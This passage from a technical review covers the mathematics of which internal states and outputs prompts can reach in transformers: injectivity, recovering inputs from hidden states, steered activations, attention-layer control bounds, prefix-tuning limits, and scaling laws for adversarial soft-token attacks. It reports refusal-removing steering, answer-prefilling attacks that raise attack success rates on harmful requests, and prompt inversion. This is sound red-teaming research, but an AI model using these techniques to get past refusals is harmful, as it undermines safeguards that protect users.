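For internal states, exact reachability is an extremely strict requirement. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that decoder-only transformers almost surely have this property. For any two prompts $s$ and $s'$ with last positions $n$ and $n'$,

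$$s\ne s'\ \Rightarrow\ h_n^{(L)}(s)\ne h_{n'}^{(L)}(s')$$

"Almost surely" means with probability one over the random draw of the initial weights. The proof first fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function $g(\theta)$ of the weights $\theta$. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero. For example, $\theta^2-1$ is zero only at $1$ and $-1$, and a random draw from a bell curve has probability zero of being exactly either value.

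The last step is to show that $g$ is not zero everywhere, which requires only one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can switch off all layers, so that the last state is just the token's embedding plus a position vector. If they differ only earlier, we can set up a head that attends almost entirely to the first difference. A context window allows only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the exceptional weights for all pairs together still have measure zero. Training does not change this, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of weights that has volume to a set that has none.

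Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no collisions. They also took ten prompts whose states were especially close together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each in turn, and again found none. A tolerance has to be judged against the distances between states, which differ by layer. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last layer. A tolerance of 0.1 would therefore merge at least two different prompts in the first layer, but none of the 100,000 in the last.

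The theorem assumes exact real numbers and sets no minimum distance between two states. It is therefore compatible with the representational collapse that Barbero and colleagues found, where the states differ by less than the computer can store. Limited precision also makes some collisions unavoidable, because long prompts outnumber the possible states. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values, or about $10^{19{,}728}$. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that at a length of about 4,200 tokens. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in its prompt sets when the states were rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

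Suppose the target is the last state of a German prompt, and the searcher wants to reproduce it with the English request "Name a French river" plus a trigger. By injectivity, only the German prompt has that state, and it doesn't contain the English request. The target is therefore almost surely not exactly reachable, however many positions are free. Any search that tries to reproduce one prompt's state with a different prompt can only find an approximate match.

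### Recovering an input from its states

Since each state belongs to a single input, one can in principle work out the input from the state. This is easy for someone who has the states at every position in one layer, because the causal mask splits the search into one token at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues call their algorithm SipIt. At position 1, the state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one produces the observed state. It keeps this token and does the same at position 2, then at position 3, and so on. For an input of $T$ tokens this takes at most

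$$T\,|\mathcal V|=20\times 50{,}304\approx 1\text{ million checks}$$

for 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,304. The number of whole sequences of this length is $50{,}304^{20}\approx10^{94}$.

SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds per prompt. An older method that uses gradients to optimise the whole prompt recovered none of the prompts. SipIt still works when the states are noisy, as long as the error in a state is less than half the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens. In each of two larger models with weights stored in 4 bits, it recovered all 50 test prompts and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token on average.

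Gradient descent can recover a prompt even when its intermediate steps are not real tokens. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), Słowikowski and Majewski optimised a soft token at each position of 10-token prompts in GPT-2 Small and converted it into a real token only at the end. Their standard setting recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and a setting with twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens recovered 97.5%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all 100 at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more thorough soft-token setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

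Most of the errors were on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings are close to those of other tokens. A soft token can therefore closely reproduce the target state and still be nearest to the wrong real token. Słowikowski and Majewski could detect such errors without knowing the original text, because once they chose a wrong token, that token and the ones after it no longer reproduced the observed states. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery.

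Someone who has only the last state cannot work token by token. The state depends on all tokens at once, so there is no way to confirm the first token before choosing the others. Injectivity still guarantees that there is only one answer, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for finding it to future work. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, attempted a very similar task: recovering random inputs from the logits for a single output token. These logits are the last state multiplied by $W_U$ and so contain nearly the same information. Their gradient-based search works on mixtures of tokens and restarts periodically. It recovered the following shares of inputs exactly:

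| Input length in tokens | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 99.9% | 99.3% | 93.7% | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 93.8% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Over all lengths, the method from Skapars and colleagues recovered 79.5% of inputs on TinyStories, compared with 11.8% for GCG. When they gave it 25 tokens of output text instead of the logits, it recovered only 3.6%, because many inputs lead to the same text. They also point out that a search may fail because the input doesn't exist, because it has a different length, or because the search missed it.

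In a trigger search, the target is usually a state at the template tokens after the trigger, and all the free tokens affect that state together. This makes the search harder than one whose target specifies a state at each free position, where the searcher can choose the tokens from left to right and check each one.

### Can text reproduce a steered state?

Steering experiments often serve as evidence about prompts. If adding a vector to the internal states stops a model from refusing, it is tempting to conclude that some text could do the same. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, object that steered states are almost surely out of reach for any prompt. A function is surjective if every point in its output space has an input that leads there. Their argument has four premises:

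1. There are only countably many prompts, and finitely many within a context window. The states that prompts produce are therefore scattered points in a continuous space.
2. For a fixed prompt, the states are real-analytic functions of the weights.
3. The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, and training does not move them into a set of measure zero.
4. The steering vector $v$ is either a random draw from a continuous distribution or a difference of means that someone computes from the model's own states. In the latter case, it is also a real-analytic function of the weights.

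The rest follows the injectivity proof. Take the steered state of one prompt and the ordinary state of another, and consider the squared distance between them as a function of the weights:

$$g(\theta)=\big\|\,h(s';\theta)-\big(h(s;\theta)+\lambda v(\theta)\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the steering strength. If at least one choice of weights makes $g$ positive, then the probability that the two states coincide is zero. There are only countably many prompts $s'$, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

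There is an exception when each side of the contrast set contains only one prompt, so that $v=h(x^+)-h(x^-)$. Adding $v$ with strength 1 to the state of $x^-$ then gives exactly the state of $x^+$, which the prompt $x^+$ produces. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts on each side. They also prove that even if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one position, the states almost surely differ at the next.

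### How well the premises hold

The first premise is secure, and it provides most of the argument for a random vector. If the vector is added after only one layer, a match requires $\lambda v$ to equal one of finitely many differences between ordinary states. When $v$ is drawn from a continuous distribution, $\lambda v$ almost surely equals none of them.

The second premise holds for models with smooth activation functions such as GELU but, as stated, fails for ReLU, which has a kink at zero, and for mixture-of-experts models, which switch abruptly between sub-networks. The third premise rests on a theorem about full-batch or mini-batch gradient descent in exact arithmetic. Developers usually train large models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam and in reduced precision, which the theorem as stated does not cover. These gaps give no reason to expect exact matches, but the claim of probability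 zero strictly applies only to an idealised model.

For difference-of-means vectors, the proof also assumes that the contrast prompts vary in length and that no position has the same token in all prompts of a set. Mishra and colleagues consider this true of all practical contrast sets. However, prompts in a chat template violate the second assumption because they all begin with the same markers, so the written proof does not apply to them. The conclusion probably still holds, since it would fail only if $g$ were zero for every possible choice of weights.

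Rounding also affects the claim. For example, a steering vector smaller than the rounding error leaves the state unchanged, so the original prompt reproduces it. Mishra and colleagues say their theorem does not cover quantisation, although their experiments on a 4-bit Llama model gave results similar to those at normal precision.

### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested the claim on the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that removes refusals and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

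In one test, the researchers ran SipIt on the steered states. With ordinary states, the closest token at each position was almost zero distance away, and SipIt recovered the prompts. With steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because even the closest token was far away. When they took the closest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it without any sign of steering.

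SipIt tried the entire vocabulary at the first position and found no match, so no prompt of the same length can reproduce the whole sequence of steered states. But the first position has only as many possible states as there are tokens, while later positions have vastly more. A searcher who wants a steered state only at the closing template tokens doesn't need to match the first position, and the test doesn't cover that case.

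The other test allowed longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request. Such examples are known to reduce refusals. The researchers measured how far the states at the request and answer tokens were from the steered states at the same tokens. In Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though the model refused less often with 32 or 64 examples. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly.

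This is weak evidence about what text can reach, because nobody had optimised the examples to match the steered states. Part of the change may come from the length of the inserted text rather than its content. Comparing with neutral filler, or measuring only along the steering direction, would be more informative. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of search cannot rule out a matching prompt. They also tried automatic prompt rewriting and up to 15 soft tokens, without success.

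### Near matches and equal behaviour

Even if every premise holds, the theorem excludes only exact matches. The injectivity result implies that two paraphrases of the same question never have the same last state either, yet a model may well answer them the same way. A steered state is therefore not special just because no prompt matches it exactly. The important questions are how close the nearest reachable state is and whether the remaining difference affects the answer. The theorem does not give this distance, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Methods that optimise text towards steered states, such as Steering-SSR, aim only for a near match, so the theorem does not rule out their success.

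A model can produce a target behaviour even when its internal states are not close to the target states. When Mishra and colleagues showed the Llama model a steered answer and asked it to copy the text, it did so word for word, but its internal states did not align with the steered ones. They also forced models to begin their answers with a word typical of compliance. On 572 harmful requests, this raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% for steering. They measured success by checking for stock refusal phrases, which can overstate it, and the attack requires a service that lets users write the start of the answer.

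Forcing the first word never worked on a version of the same Llama model that had been trained to withstand disturbances to its internal states, but steering still succeeded on 91.0% of requests. This supports Mishra and colleagues' warning against inferring that a model is vulnerable to prompts because it is vulnerable to steering, although a different text attack might still succeed.

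## What a limited number of tokens can do in one attention layer

An attention head's output is a weighted average, so a free token can affect it only through the share of attention it receives and the value vector it contributes. Both are bounded, which limits how far a given number of free tokens can move the output. Bhargava and colleagues derive such a limit for a single attention layer and call it the Self-Attention Control Theorem.

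### Splitting the output of a head

Take one head and an input with $k$ free and $m$ imposed tokens. The free tokens enter the layer as the vectors $u_1,\dots,u_k$ and the imposed ones as $x_1,\dots,x_m$. At imposed position $i$, the exponentiated scores for the two groups add up to

$$g_i=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\!\Big(\frac{x_iW_QW_K^{\top}x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big),\qquad F_i=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp\!\Big(\frac{x_iW_QW_K^{\top}u_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)$$

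The free tokens together receive the share $a_i=F_i/(g_i+F_i)$ of the attention, and the imposed tokens receive the rest. The head's output is therefore

$$y_i=(1-a_i)\,c_i+a_i\,f_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the output the head would give if the input contained only the imposed tokens, and $f_i$ is the attention-weighted average of the free tokens' value vectors. A searcher can change $a_i$ and $f_i$ but not $c_i$.

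### The Self-Attention Control Theorem

Suppose that the target for position $i$ is the output $y_i^*$. Any vector can be split into a part that is parallel to $y_i^*$ and a part that is orthogonal to it, marked $\perp$. If $y_i=y_i^*$, then nothing orthogonal may remain, so the contributions of the free and the imposed tokens have to cancel:

$$(1-a_i)\,c_i^{\perp}=-a_i\,f_i^{\perp}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\|c_i^{\perp}\|=\frac{F_i}{g_i}\,\|f_i^{\perp}\|$$

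The second equation holds because $a_i/(1-a_i)=F_i/g_i$. Both factors that involve the free tokens have a maximum:

- The average $f_i$ cannot be longer than the longest value vector in it. Its length is at most $\sigma_vM_u$, where $M_u$ is the length of the longest free vector and $\sigma_v$ is the largest singular value of $W_V$, that is, the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector.
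- No free token's score can exceed $\alpha=\sigma_q\sigma_{\text{key}}M_uM_x/\sqrt{d_k}$. Here $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_{\text{key}}$ are the largest singular values of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and $M_x$ is the length of the longest imposed vector. With $k$ free tokens, $F_i$ is therefore at most $ke^{\alpha}$.

A reachable target must therefore satisfy $\|c_i^{\perp}\|\le k\gamma_i$ at every imposed position. Conversely, it is unreachable if, for any $i$,

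$$\|c_i^{\perp}\|>k\,\gamma_i,\qquad \gamma_i=\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_vM_u$$

For example, suppose there are ten imposed tokens, each with a score of 0, so $g_i=10$. Let $\alpha=1$ and $\sigma_vM_u=1$. Then $\gamma_i=e/10\approx0.27$. If the orthogonal component has length 0.9, three free tokens are too few, because they can cancel at most 0.82. Four can cancel up to 1.09, so the theorem does not rule them out. With 100 imposed tokens, $\gamma_i$ is ten times smaller and the searcher needs at least 34 free tokens. Bhargava and colleagues remark that a larger $g_i$ may make a target easier to reach, but their formula implies the opposite, since $g_i$ is in the denominator.

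### Why passing the test proves little

The theorem can show that a target is unreachable, but not that it is reachable. In the example, let $c_i=(0.3,\,0.9)$ and let the target be $(1,0)$. Four free tokens pass the test, but their values must point mostly downwards to cancel the 0.9, which leaves little length for the first coordinate. The best they can achieve is about $(0.44,\,0)$. No number of free tokens reaches $(1,0)$, because an average of vectors no longer than 1 can have length 1 only if they are all the same. The theorem does not rule this target out because it depends only on the target's direction, not its length.

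It also allows any free vectors of length at most $M_u$, so it applies to soft tokens as well as real ones. The vocabulary may not contain a token with the required score and value.

The test becomes weak when $\alpha$ is large. If all vectors enter the layer with about the same length, as the rescaling step tends to ensure, $c_i$ cannot be much longer than $\sigma_vM_u$. The test can then exclude a target only if, roughly, $ke^{\alpha}$ is smaller than $g_i$. With $\alpha=10$, $e^{\alpha}$ is about 22,000, so the test could not exclude a target even with a single free token against ten thousand imposed tokens with scores of 0. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the test can be too optimistic, especially if a few singular values are much larger than the others.

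The theorem also applies only to the output of one head, and Bhargava and colleagues leave extending it to several layers as an open problem.

### Adding the causal mask

The attention formula in the theorem has no causal mask, so every imposed position can attend to every free one. Bhargava and colleagues do not work out the masked case, but the derivation above needs only two changes. Let $k_i$ be the number of free positions before imposed position $i$, and let $g_i$ and $c_i$ include only the imposed tokens up to and including $i$. A target is then unreachable if, for any imposed position $i$,

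$$\|c_i^{\perp}\|>k_i\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_vM_u,\qquad g_i=\sum_{\substack{j\le i\\ j\ \text{imposed}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{x_iW_QW_K^{\top}x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)$$

Rotary encodings change the scores in $g_i$ but not the maximum $\alpha$, because a rotation leaves the lengths of queries and keys unchanged.

The table gives the largest orthogonal component that the free tokens could cancel in the 15-token input with the request "Name a French river" and three free positions. As before, all imposed scores are 0, $\alpha=1$ and $\sigma_vM_u=1$.

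| Imposed token | Imposed tokens up to it | Prefix | Infix | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Name" | 4 | 2.04 | 0 | 0 |
| "French" | 6 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0 |
| Last template token | 12 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

A prefix can change the head's output most at the earliest imposed tokens, where it competes with the fewest other tokens for attention. A suffix cannot affect the request, so it can reach a target at a request token only if the head already produces that target. At the last template token, the limit is the same for all three placements, so within one layer this bound gives no reason to prefer any of them for a target there.

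Using the unmasked formula for a causal model can wrongly rule out reachable targets. At the first of ten imposed tokens, for example, it includes the nine later tokens in $g_i$ and gives $\gamma_i=0.27$ instead of 2.72. The masked and unmasked formulas agree only at the last imposed token, provided all free tokens come before it.

### What a prefix leaves unchanged

Because of the same split of the output, a prefix cannot change how a single layer divides attention among the tokens after the prefix, as Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) show in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* They study prefix-tuning, which learns separate free vectors for each layer instead of choosing tokens. Every prefix of real or soft tokens is a special case, so the limits of prefix-tuning apply to text prefixes too.

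Let $w_{ij}$ be the attention weight from position $i$ to an imposed token $j$ without the prefix, and $w'_{ij}$ the weight with it. If $s_{ij}$ is the score, then

$$w'_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{g_i+F_i}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{g_i}\cdot\frac{g_i}{g_i+F_i}=(1-a_i)\,w_{ij}$$

A prefix multiplies a head's attention weights on the other tokens by the same factor. If a head gives three tokens 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention and a prefix then takes half of the total, the weights become 30%, 15% and 5%, so the first token still gets twice as much attention as the second.

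The rest of the output, $a_if_i$, is a bias added by the prefix. If the prefix is a single vector $u$, then $f_i=uW_V$ whatever the other tokens are, so the bias points in the same direction and only its strength varies. A prefix of $k$ vectors can produce biases in a space of at most $k$ dimensions. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes did not make full use of this space, because attention was divided among the prefix vectors in almost the same way for every input. They suspect that attracting attention through a vector's key conflicts with setting the direction of the bias through its value.

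In one experiment, a transformer with one layer and one head was trained to sort ten digits in ascending order. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix gave 0%. The model attended to small numbers first, and the prefix could not reverse that. Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the required skill. A one-layer model trained on an equal mixture of four tasks reached at least 90% on each task with a suitable prefix.

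With a ten-vector prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks could combine two of them, sorting the digits and adding one to each with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurred, a task it had not learned. A four-layer model could learn this task through a small weight update, which reached 92% accuracy, but a 12-vector prefix with the same number of trainable parameters reached 0%.

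Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot create new adversarial behaviour, and that successful attacks, such as those by Zou and colleagues, therefore show that safety training hides unwanted skills without removing them. This fits their experiments, but sorting digits in small models is very different from refusing requests in a chat model. They leave open how far the limitations apply to large models.

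### Deeper layers

From the second layer onwards, a prefix can change how attention is divided, because the first layer's bias affects the queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues show this for a simplified model without residual connections or feed-forward sublayers. With a one-vector prefix, whose value is $\mu=uW_V$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ in the second layer is proportional to

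$$\begin{aligned}y_iHy_j^{\top}={}&(1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,c_iHc_j^{\top}+a_i(1-a_j)\,\mu Hc_j^{\top}\\&+(1-a_i)a_j\,c_iH\mu^{\top}+a_ia_j\,\mu H\mu^{\top}\end{aligned}$$

where $H=W_QW_K^{\top}$ for the second layer. The second term can favour one token over another. Suppose that $H$ is the identity matrix, $c_i=(1,1)$, and two earlier tokens have the outputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Without a prefix, both have a score of 2 and get equal attention. Now a prefix with $\mu=(4,0)$ takes half of the attention at every position. The scores become 7.5 and 5.5, and (leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$) the first token gets $e^2\approx7.4$ times as much attention as the second.

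Even so, each new term contains at most one of the vectors $c_i$ and $c_j$. A prefix cannot change $H$, which determines how these two vectors interact, but retraining the weights can.

At the template tokens after a suffix, the first-layer algebra is the same as for a prefix. From the second layer onwards, a suffix's keys and values, unlike a prefix's, can depend on the request, because the suffix tokens have attended to it, so the direction of the bias can vary with the request. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether suffixes of real or soft tokens can achieve more than prefixes.

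### Does a prefix fail because it cannot redirect attention?

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputes that fixed attention patterns explain why prefix-tuning performs poorly on current large models. In its experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of deep language models considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more, yet performance was still poor. These results weaken the case for extending the one-layer explanation to deep models. They do not contradict the algebra for one layer, and Petrov and colleagues had already shown that the next layer's attention can change.

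Wang and colleagues instead blame the share of attention that goes to the prefix, $a_i$. If the prefix is long compared with the input, $a_i$ is large and the input has too little effect. If the input is long, $a_i$ is small and the prefix has little effect. Their method adds the learned contribution outside the attention average, so that it does not compete with the input. In tests with few training examples, it beat ordinary prefix-tuning by 29.4 percentage points on average. But it also replaces the prefix vectors with a more flexible trainable matrix, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the competition.

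The competition also affects the filler text used as a baseline for a trigger. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that no prefix leaves a standard attention head's output unchanged on every input, so such filler is never completely neutral.

### Universal approximation with long prefixes

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, provided the prefix can be as long as necessary and the model's weights are suitable.

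This is compatible with the earlier algebra. The prefix still cannot change the relative attention among the other tokens, but with many prefix vectors the bias $a_if_i$ can become a complicated function of the vector at position $i$. Each prefix vector then works like an entry in a lookup table, with a key that selects the inputs it applies to and a value that supplies the answer. Functions of a whole sequence also require more layers. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), the required depth grows linearly with sequence length.

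The result shows only that such models exist, and a given pretrained model may not be one. The 2023 paper points out that no prefix can help if a feed-forward sublayer erases all information about the input. The prefix may also have to be extremely long. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) cites a bound of $O(\varepsilon^{-O(p^2)})$ on the prompt length for an error of $\varepsilon$, where $p$ is the dimension of the function's input. If the exponent were exactly $p^2$, halving the error for $p=3$ would multiply the length by 512.

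In April 2024, two months after posting the universality result, Petrov and colleagues softened the abstract of their 2023 paper to describe prefix-tuning as "potentially" rather than "strictly" less expressive than retraining all the weights.

### Real tokens are more limited

The universality result applies to freely chosen vectors, but real tokens offer far fewer choices. The 2023 paper illustrates this with a count. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens reads one prompt token and one user token, then answers with one token. There are $V^V$ ways to assign an answer to each user token, but changing the prompt token can select at most $V$ of them. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single soft token, whose vector can be chosen freely, can select any of the $V^V$. In LLaMA-7B, an ordinary model, they obtained 24,426 different completions by trying all 32,000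 tokens as the prompt, and at least 46,812 by varying one soft token.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves that one finite transformer, built for the purpose, can compute every computable function if it gets the right prompt of real tokens. But *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no transformer can solve every task with prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the required answers. Here, a task is a set of queries with their correct answers, and a single prompt has to work for all of them.

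They also find that prompts much shorter than the task rarely help a model that fails without a prompt. When prompts are much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer to all queries with the same length and last token. This is a defect for someone who wants one prompt to support many different answers, but it could help an attacker who wants the same output after any request.

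Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a prompt of polynomial length can bring the loss below a given value is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer. Unless P = NP, no efficient test can work for every transformer and every target, so it is unsurprising that an easily computed condition like the one in the Self-Attention Control Theorem settles only some cases.

### What a prompt cannot do in a Bayesian model

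Another limit comes from what the model learned in training rather than from its attention layers. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a pretrained model as an ideal Bayesian predictor. Meta-learning here means training on many tasks $\tau$, so that the model learns to infer from the context which task it faces. After a prompt $s$ and further text $x$, the ideal prediction for the next token $z$ is

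$$P(z\mid s,x)=\int P(z\mid\tau,x)\,P(\tau\mid s,x)\,d\tau$$

A prompt can change only the probabilities $P(\tau\mid s,x)$ of the tasks. If a single target task had positive probability in training, a sufficiently long prompt can raise its probability close to 1. But a prompt cannot add a substantially new task, and in many cases it cannot produce a chosen mixture of known tasks.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with coin flips. They trained small networks on sequences from coins whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the ideal prediction for heads is $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a prompt of one head and five tails gives a prediction of 25%, and a longer prompt with 20% heads gets closer to the coin's true chance.

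No prompt of coin flips works when the target is an equal mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin. The ideal model would have to assign high probability to these two values and none to anything in between, but each flip in the prompt only shifts or narrows a single peak of probability. In the experiments, even soft prompts could not fully adapt the networks to the mixture, but changing the weights could.

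On the single coin, six soft tokens did better than the best possible sequence of six real flips. Soft tokens can put a network into internal states that no real input produces, and they even made untrained networks predict well. The Bayesian theory does not cover this effect, and Genewein and colleagues consider its limits unclear. They also point out that for the largest models it is hard to tell which tasks are substantially new, because nobody knows the full range of tasks in their training data.

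## How many free tokens a target needs

Counting the possible triggers and targets gives a rough estimate of how many free tokens a whole model needs for a given target, which the limits for a single attention layer do not provide. Experiments with soft and real tokens can then correct the estimate.

### Counting triggers and targets

One way to count is in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices it takes to single out one option. A vocabulary of 50,304 tokens offers $\log_2 50{,}304\approx15.6$ bits per free position. An internal state of 512 numbers with 16 bits each has $512\times16=8{,}192$ bits. If every possible state of this kind is to have its own trigger, there must be at least as many triggers of length $k$ as states:

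$$50{,}304^{k}\ge 2^{8192}\quad\Rightarrow\quad k\ge\frac{8192}{15.6}\approx 524.5$$

At least 525 free tokens are therefore necessary.

This bound is only nominal, because it counts every bit pattern the state could store, and inputs can produce only a tiny share of them. A search usually has one particular target, which a single token may be enough to reach. However, 525 tokens don't guarantee success, since many triggers may lead to similar states and leave most of the possible states unreached.

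The bound also assumes an exact match. If each of the 512 numbers only has to be right to 4 bits, the target has 2,048 bits and the count falls to 132 tokens. If the target is a projection on one direction, to a precision of 8 bits, even one free token offers more than enough choices, though it's possible that none of them has the desired effect.

Counting gives a firmer limit for output strings. With greedy decoding and fixed imposed tokens, each trigger leads to one answer, so $k$ free tokens can produce at most $V^k$ different answers, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. There are $V^t$ strings of $t$ tokens, so at most a fraction $V^{k-t}$ of them is reachable. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, three free tokens can reach at most one in 50,304 of all four-token strings. Some long strings still need only a short trigger. For example, a short request can elicit all 26 letters of the alphabet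 because the model has already learned the sequence. The limit is therefore most informative for random targets.

### A linear law for soft tokens

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how many random output tokens a searcher can control in eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Fort filled the input with random tokens, drew a random string of $t$ tokens as the target, and turned the first $a$ input tokens into soft tokens by adding a freely adjustable vector to each one's embedding. In the standard set-up, these $a$ tokens were the whole input. An optimiser then adjusted the vectors for up to 300 gradient steps to make the target more probable.

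The score of each run was the share of target tokens that the model ranked highest, given the correct tokens before them. This share falls as the target gets longer, and $t_{\max}$ is the length at which a fitted curve passes 50%. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of soft tokens:

$$t_{\max}=\kappa a$$

The attack multiplier $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens controlled per soft token. In Pythia-70m, a small research model, $t_{\max}$ was 24.6 for one soft token, 53.4 for two, 103.2 for four and 345.6 for sixteen. The fitted value is $\kappa=24.2$. One soft token therefore controls about 24 output tokens, but only in the sense that about half of the tokens in a random target of that length come out right.

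The law also covers weaker attacks. If the optimiser may change only a fraction $f$ of the numbers in each embedding, and if the same vectors have to produce $n$ different targets after $n$ different contexts, then

$$t_{\max}=\frac{\kappa fa}{n}$$

Twelve combinations of $a$, $f$ and $n$ in Pythia-1.4b fell close to this line. One example used a model with 1,024 numbers per embedding and a prompt containing the sum "1 + 2 =" with a short introduction. Changing 25 numbers in the first token's embedding made the model answer "turtle", and changing all 1,024 made it recite a 40-token poem.

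### Attack resistance

To compare models of different widths, Fort converts $\kappa$ into bits. A soft token has $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each, and it controls $\kappa$ output tokens of $\log_2V$ bits each. The ratio is the attack resistance:

$$\chi=\frac{dp}{\kappa\log_2V}=\frac{512\times16}{24.2\times15.6}\approx21.7\quad\text{for Pythia-70m}$$

The searcher thus has to control about 22 bits of input for every bit of output. (The paper at one point gives $2^{2048}$ as the number of possible vectors for $d=512$, but its results use the correct exponent, 8,192.)

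| Model | $d$ | $\kappa$ | $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3b) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3b) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

In Fort's geometric explanation, each possible output string corresponds to a region in the space of soft tokens. If this space has many dimensions compared with the number of bits in the target, a region for the desired string is likely to lie close to any starting point. On this view, $\kappa$ should grow in proportion to $d$, and $\chi$ should be about the same everywhere.

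Within the Pythia family this holds fairly well, as $\chi$ stays between 15 and 25 while the number of parameters grows 40-fold. But Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4b have the same width, and their $\kappa$ values differ by a factor of three, so width cannot be the only cause. In Phi-1, $t_{\max}$ also grew faster than the law predicts, from 32 with one soft token to 205 with four. The fitted constants depend somewhat on which runs are used. For Pythia-1.4b, the paper gives a $\kappa$ of 119 from runs that varied $a$ and $n$, and 128 from runs that varied $f$ as well.

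All eight models are small and several years old. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports a much higher capacity for Llama-3.1-8B, which is newer and larger. A single trained vector made it reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of text, or nearly 800 random tokens. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, that would be one random token for about every five numbers, whereas Pythia models needed 15 to 24 numbers per token. The gap suggests that Fort's values are not an upper limit, but it doesn't prove that newer models are easier to control, because the two experiments also used different searches and success criteria.

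### The same test with real tokens

Fort also replaced real tokens in Pythia-70m. The input was a random context of 40 tokens, and the search could change the first $a$ of them. It went from left to right, tried the whole vocabulary at each position, kept the token that made the target most probable and never returned to that position. The number of free tokens needed for a 50% success rate was:

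| Length of target | Free tokens needed | Free tokens per target token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 2 tokens | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| 4 tokens | 33.4 | 8.4 |

Fort summarises these results as about 8 input tokens per output token, or $\kappa_{\text{token}}\approx0.12$. One soft token therefore achieves as much as about 200 real ones. A user who can only type text cannot use soft tokens, but some systems insert images or retrieved documents into the model directly as vectors.

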